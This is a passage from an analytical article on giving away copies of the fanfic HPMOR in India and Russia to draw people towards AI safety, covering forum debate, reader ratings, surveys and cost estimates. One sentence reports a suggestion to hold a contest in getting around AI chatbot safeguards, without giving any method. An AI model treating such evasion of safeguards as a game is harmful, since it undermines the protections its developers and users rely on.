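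Backers and commenters questioned the plan. Saul Munn, who gave $50, asked how the books would reach the right people and whether HPMOR might put some people off alignment. Prasad replied that readers would be put off if they felt manipulated, so he wanted to offer the novel as a way to think better and let any interest in AI safety come from them. Another commenter asked why he didn't just share the link and offer a prize to anyone who got ten chapters in. Prasad said he was already sharing the link and thought most people who would read the book online had done so. He also feared that a prize would make reading a chore.

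Samin warned Prasad about Rowling's 25-copy limit. Prasad had understood that she mainly wanted to protect her fans from commercial exploitation, and said he would probably contact her agent. He doesn't mention a reply in his reports, and both of his main print orders were for well over 25 copies.

The money reached him in late June 2024. He gave 15 books to researchers, students and entrepreneurs at an AI safety meetup in Bangalore, and 101 to students at two technical universities, IIT Delhi and IIIT Delhi. He also gave a talk at each university on the risks of increasingly general AI and told students about training programmes. These books cost 360 to 425 rupees each (about $4 to $5), but he was unhappy with their quality. He then ordered 95 better ones at 799 rupees each (just under $10) to hand out in October at an AI safety hackathon and an EA conference in Bangalore.

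That makes 211 books. Prasad's final accounts list only 196, at a cost of $1,305. He probably left out the 15 from the meetup, because his earlier total cost was higher by almost exactly the price of 15 books at 425 rupees each. He planned to ask readers whether they would like "the volume 2", which suggests that each book held only part of the novel. If so, his prices are not comparable with the cost of a complete copy in Russia.

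Prasad had loosely forecast that 85 per cent of the books would be read in full. He put a code in them that linked to a survey, and at one point almost 60 per cent of recipients had responded. He then decided to make people fill in a form before getting a book, and to ask them two months later whether they had read it or lent it to anyone. But he did not publish how many people finished it.

When he closed the project, he wrote that people had been more reluctant to fill in the form than he expected. He had also hoped that readers would ask him for more copies and look for others who might enjoy the novel, but they did this less than he expected. The giveaway had sometimes felt "a bit forced", and he did not think it was worth more effort. He wrote that the few people who loved the book "loved it a lot but it does not scale easily".

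Prasad thought the later books had done more good because he gave them out mainly at elite universities and at EA, rationalist and forecasting events, where people were already close to being interested. Such people are also more likely to take up AI safety without his help.

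## Results, follow-up and renewed criticism, 2025 to 2026

On 23 January 2025 Samin posted an appeal on LessWrong and on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists. He had contact details for 1,500 students and former students who had received HPMOR after winning olympiads, but nobody was using the details. Samin wrote that he had no time to do so himself and that everyone else in the Russian-speaking EA community was busy too. The emails meant to lead readers from the novel to a career had hardly begun.

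### A list nobody was using

More than 60 of the 1,500 had won medals at the IMO or the IOI. Russia can send six contestants a year to the IMO and four to the IOI, so its full teams would take six years to fill 60 places. Probably few outreach projects have reached so large a share of such a small group.

The organisers had followed up only once, by emailing some recipients who were still at school about the Atlas Fellowship. This programme, backed by EA donors, offered talented teenagers from around the world a scholarship and a summer course in the San Francisco Bay Area. A couple of the recipients became fellows. Samin didn't say how many people received the email, so the success rate is unknown. Emailing olympiad winners who had not been sent the novel might have worked as well. Becoming a fellow while at school is also far from getting a job in AI safety.

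Samin wanted a Russian speaker who understood the risks of AI to go through the medallists one by one, send the most promising a short summary of the problem and offer them a call. He thought this would be a slightly better use of most researchers' time than the technical alignment work they would otherwise do. At two hours each, all 60 medallists would take about three working weeks, which is little time to spend testing the idea, even for someone who thinks Samin greatly overrates its value.

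Apparently nobody took the job, and in May 2026 Samin was still asking for ideas about what to do with "these very capable people". In October 2025 he had published a LessWrong post called *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* ("x-risk" means a risk to humanity's existence). He did not mention trying the automated approach on the prizewinners when he wrote about them again.

By February 2025 the organisers had distributed about 15,000 of the 21,000 copies, most of them to the campaign's backers. They had sent 2,126 copies to libraries that requested them, about twice as many as by August 2024. Since then they had sent only about 100 more copies to olympiad winners. Samin called sending books to random libraries "cool" but hoped someone would find a better idea. A library copy costs about as much to deliver as any other, and he can't tell who reads it. The organisers' own spending of 2.2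 million rubles was worth a little over $20,000 at the February 2025 exchange rate.

Most of the suggestions Samin received were about the spare books. One commenter proposed a contest in mathematics, essay writing or getting around the safeguards of AI chatbots, with cash for the top three and novels for the runners-up, but admitted that it would take a lot of organising. Samin, who had more books than he could use but lacked people with time, answered that it would be cool if someone did it. Another commenter suggested chess players, and medical students, who might like the novel's hostility to death, and also wondered about Russians with ties to China, who might be able to influence how people there think about AI. Under Samin's earlier post, *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*, someone had suggested sending 20 copies to each local EA group.

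### The argument on the forums

The first critic on the EA Forum mistook Samin's project for Yagudin's 2019 plan and accused him of wasting a $28,000 grant. Samin corrected this, and another user told the critic to be more careful, having seen them confuse two groups once before in the past two months. The correction resolved the complaint about EA money but not the critic's other complaint, that the organisers had sent out books and then failed to follow up. Samin had said nearly the same thing in his own post.

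The critic also assumed that most recipients either had not read the novel or had enjoyed it without caring about its message. Samin replied that every recipient had asked for the book. Many of them therefore probably read it, but asking for the book is weak evidence that they cared about its message.

Two IMO medallists then disagreed about the idea itself. One was glad that Samin had not used grant money, but did not think science olympiad medallists were an especially useful audience and saw no value in giving the novel to potential alignment researchers. The other called the plan "extremely reasonable", having got into AI safety partly through reading HPMOR ten years earlier, though that was years before Samin started mailing it to winners. Both were well placed to judge the audience, but neither had data about anyone else.

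Neel Nanda, who was on Britain's IMO team and now studies how neural networks work internally, has given a fuller account of a similar path. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Neel Nanda on What is Going on Inside Neural Networks*, he said that HPMOR had "a very special place" in his heart and was among the things he read when young that drew him towards effective altruism. He also credited LessWrong and his university's EA society. He had planned a career in finance but changed his mind near the end of his degree, then spent a year on internships at several research groups. He described himself as averse to risk and said that having many friends working on the same problem helped. Finding the work fun and discovering that he was good at it mattered more to him than abstract argument.

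If Nanda's case is typical, the novel can get a reader interested, but other people and institutions have to build on that interest. A student in Russia has far fewer of them nearby, which supports Samin's view that the missing follow-up was the important part.

Samin went much further in the same thread, writing that, anecdotally, "approximately everyone" of Russian origin now working on AI safety had got into it because of HPMOR. A few days earlier, an IOI gold medallist had contacted him while working through ARENA, a training course in technical AI safety skills. Samin didn't say whether this person had received one of his copies. As the novel's Russian publisher, he is more likely than most to meet people who came to the field through it. Even if he is right, most of these people probably read the free text or bought the crowdfunded edition, because the parcels to winners began only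 in December 2022. His claim is therefore weak evidence that posting the novel to prizewinners worked, though it is good evidence of the novel's influence among Russian speakers.

Commenters in the thread also made a different case for the book from Habryka's in 2019, which was that HPMOR teaches readers to think well. Dylan Richardson, who was more hopeful about the giveaway than other commenters, thought the novel mattered more as a fun introduction to related ideas than for any insight it contained. He compared it to *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 film about an accident at a nuclear power station, which he thought had helped shape public attitudes to nuclear power. Samin agreed that most of the book's impact came from this appeal. Elsewhere in the thread he wrote that the novel gives readers something like EA values and makes them act on them, and that this matters much more than any feeling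 for alignment they pick up.

That claim about the book is more modest and easier to believe, but it also makes the gift harder to defend as simple education. On LessWrong, one commenter wrote that the plan "screams 'cult tactic'" and asked whether the point of EA was to find valuable people who would help the EA community, or valuable projects that would help everyone else. Samin answered that he wanted capable people to learn about what is probably the most important problem humanity has faced, and to be able to work on it if they decided they wanted to. Another user advised against leaving copies in hotels because it would look too much like the Mormon scriptures in Marriott's rooms.

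LessWrong users had argued about a similar charge before, in a discussion that touched on the 2019 plan. One said a hostile observer could accuse the plan's supporters of preying on innocent, clever people and filling their heads with scary stories about AI. Another replied that a recruiter's reason for choosing someone matters. This user considered it fairly innocent to choose contest winners because they are better than most people at understanding arguments for or against a claim. The user thought it would be worse to take predictions of imminent AI to people who already felt they had no future, because they would be inclined to believe them anyway.

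Samin's project meets this standard reasonably well, since he selected people for winning olympiads. But his list contains only winners who also wanted this novel, and he wrote that he wanted to "alignment-pill" them, slang for converting someone to a view. Whoever makes the calls could address much of the criticism by also presenting the best objections and accepting a refusal.

### The readers' ratings

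On 1 May 2026, Samin published his first figures on what recipients thought of the book, in *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR*. Over half of the people who rated it gave it ten out of ten. He had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, make a web page from the project's statistics, and he warned that details on the page other than the data might be wrong. His post omits the number of answers, how the organisers collected them and the spread of the lower ratings.

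The meaning of the percentage depends heavily on how many people replied. If all 1,500 recipients had replied, more than 750 of them would have loved the novel, but if only 200 had, the number could be little more than 100, or 7 per cent of recipients. People who gave up after three chapters are also less likely to send in a rating. Some recipients already knew the book when they asked for it, so their high ratings may reflect a much earlier reading.

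The ratings count against a prediction SneerClub users made in 2019, that gifted mathematicians would find the book condescending. Many prizewinners evidently didn't, at least among those who chose to request it. But enjoying a novel is far from changing career, and the post contains no figures on what readers did next.

In the same post, Samin reported that 5,500 copies, or 16,000 volumes, were left, about 500 fewer copies than in January 2025. At this rate the remaining stock would last almost fourteen years, although both copy counts are rounded and the true pace could be quite different. The organisers were still giving books away at their own expense.

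### Surveys of how people entered the field

Two surveys give some idea of how often HPMOR brings people in, whether or not anyone gave them a copy. Open Philanthropy (Open Phil), a large funder of EA and AI safety projects, ran one in 2020. It covered people doing or considering "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the far future, including by making AI safer. Advisers suggested people who had come to their attention since 2017. One of the survey's designers at Open Phil guessed that the typical respondent spent about three hours on it.

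Respondents described in their own words how they first encountered ideas from EA or nearby fields. A researcher then sorted 217 cases by source, treating HPMOR as its own category. A somewhat larger share had come through LessWrong and through HPMOR than in that year's general survey of effective altruists, which had counted the novel under LessWrong. The researcher made this comparison by eye, and in a sample this small, a few people can noticeably change a source's share.

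Under one of the survey's sorting rules, if a friend casually recommended HPMOR and the respondent loved it and moved on to LessWrong, the researcher credited the book and not the friend. The researcher reasoned that anyone could have made the recommendation, but no other book would have had the same effect. Samin's role in the giveaway is like the friend's, so the survey can support the claim that the novel draws people in, but it can't show that they needed someone to send them a printed copy.

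Respondents had first met the ideas at a median age of 20, and 27 per cent at 18 or younger, so olympiad contestants are not too young to be interested. But respondents typically came to the advisers' attention two to four years after that. Samin's first parcels went out in December 2022, and many recipients were still at school. It was too soon to expect many new researchers by the time of his appeal, and even in 2026 it is early to judge the later recipients.

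In *EA Survey 2022*, Willem Sleegers and David Moss of the research group Rethink Priorities reported on a much larger group of more than 3,500 people. The most common places respondents had first heard of EA were personal contacts (22.6 per cent) and 80,000 Hours (13.5 per cent). Books, articles and blogs accounted for 13.1 per cent. In that category, respondents mentioned Peter Singer's books most often, then *Doing Good Better*, then HPMOR.

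A book in third place can account for at most a third of its category, so HPMOR's share is at most about 4 per cent. The true figure is probably well below that, because Singer was far ahead and the category includes articles and blogs. However, some people who named LessWrong may have found it through the novel. The books that ranked higher were by the author Lawless had recommended in 2019 as a better way to introduce EA, and one was a book Lawless had named. Lawless seems to have been right about the movement as a whole. The Open Phil results suggest that HPMOR does relatively better among people drawn to work on the far future, who are closer to those the giveaways were meant to reach.

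Surveys may also miss some of the novel's readers because those readers are embarrassed to mention it. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a passage collected on the wiki page *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, writes that he still meets students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who work on AI safety and publicly credit their adviser, but later "in private they admit it was the fanfic". But both surveys, like the 2013 survey of LessWrong readers, leave out people who never got involved, and Alexander puts the novel's total readership in the hundreds of thousands.

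### The cost of one more researcher

Since the books already exist, the giveaway might be worthwhile even if it rarely works. Samin puts delivery within Russia at $5 to $10, so sending copies to 1,500 winners would cost $7,500 to $15,000. The table divides this cost by the number of recipients who became AI safety researchers and would not have done so without the book.

| Additional researchers | Cost of each at $5 a copy | Cost of each at $10 a copy |
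|---|---|---|
| None | No result for $7,500 | No result for $15,000 |
| One | $7,500 | $15,000 |
| Five | $1,500 | $3,000 |

Even the most expensive successful case costs less than a few months of a researcher's salary in most rich countries. The result depends far more on the number of additional researchers than on postage prices, and nobody has measured that number. Five additional researchers would be one in every 300 recipients. Readers who were already heading into the field don't count, however highly they rate the novel, which probably excludes some of the most enthusiastic recipients.

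These calculations leave out the volunteers' time, the other books and any follow-up. The cost per additional researcher would also be higher for a new edition. Adding the roughly $8 per copy that Samin's campaign raised would bring the total for 1,500 copies to between $19,500 and $27,000, or $3,900 to $5,400 per researcher if there were five additional researchers.

The contact list could help fill in the missing number, which a rating out of ten can't do. The organisers could invite a randomly chosen half of the 1,500 to a call or a course, invite the other half six months later, and compare what the two groups had done in the meantime. With so few likely researchers, the comparison would probably be too small to detect an effect on careers, but it could show whether an invitation gets readers to take a first step, such as applying for a course. It would not show whether the novel had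 made them more willing to accept, because everyone on the list has received the book.
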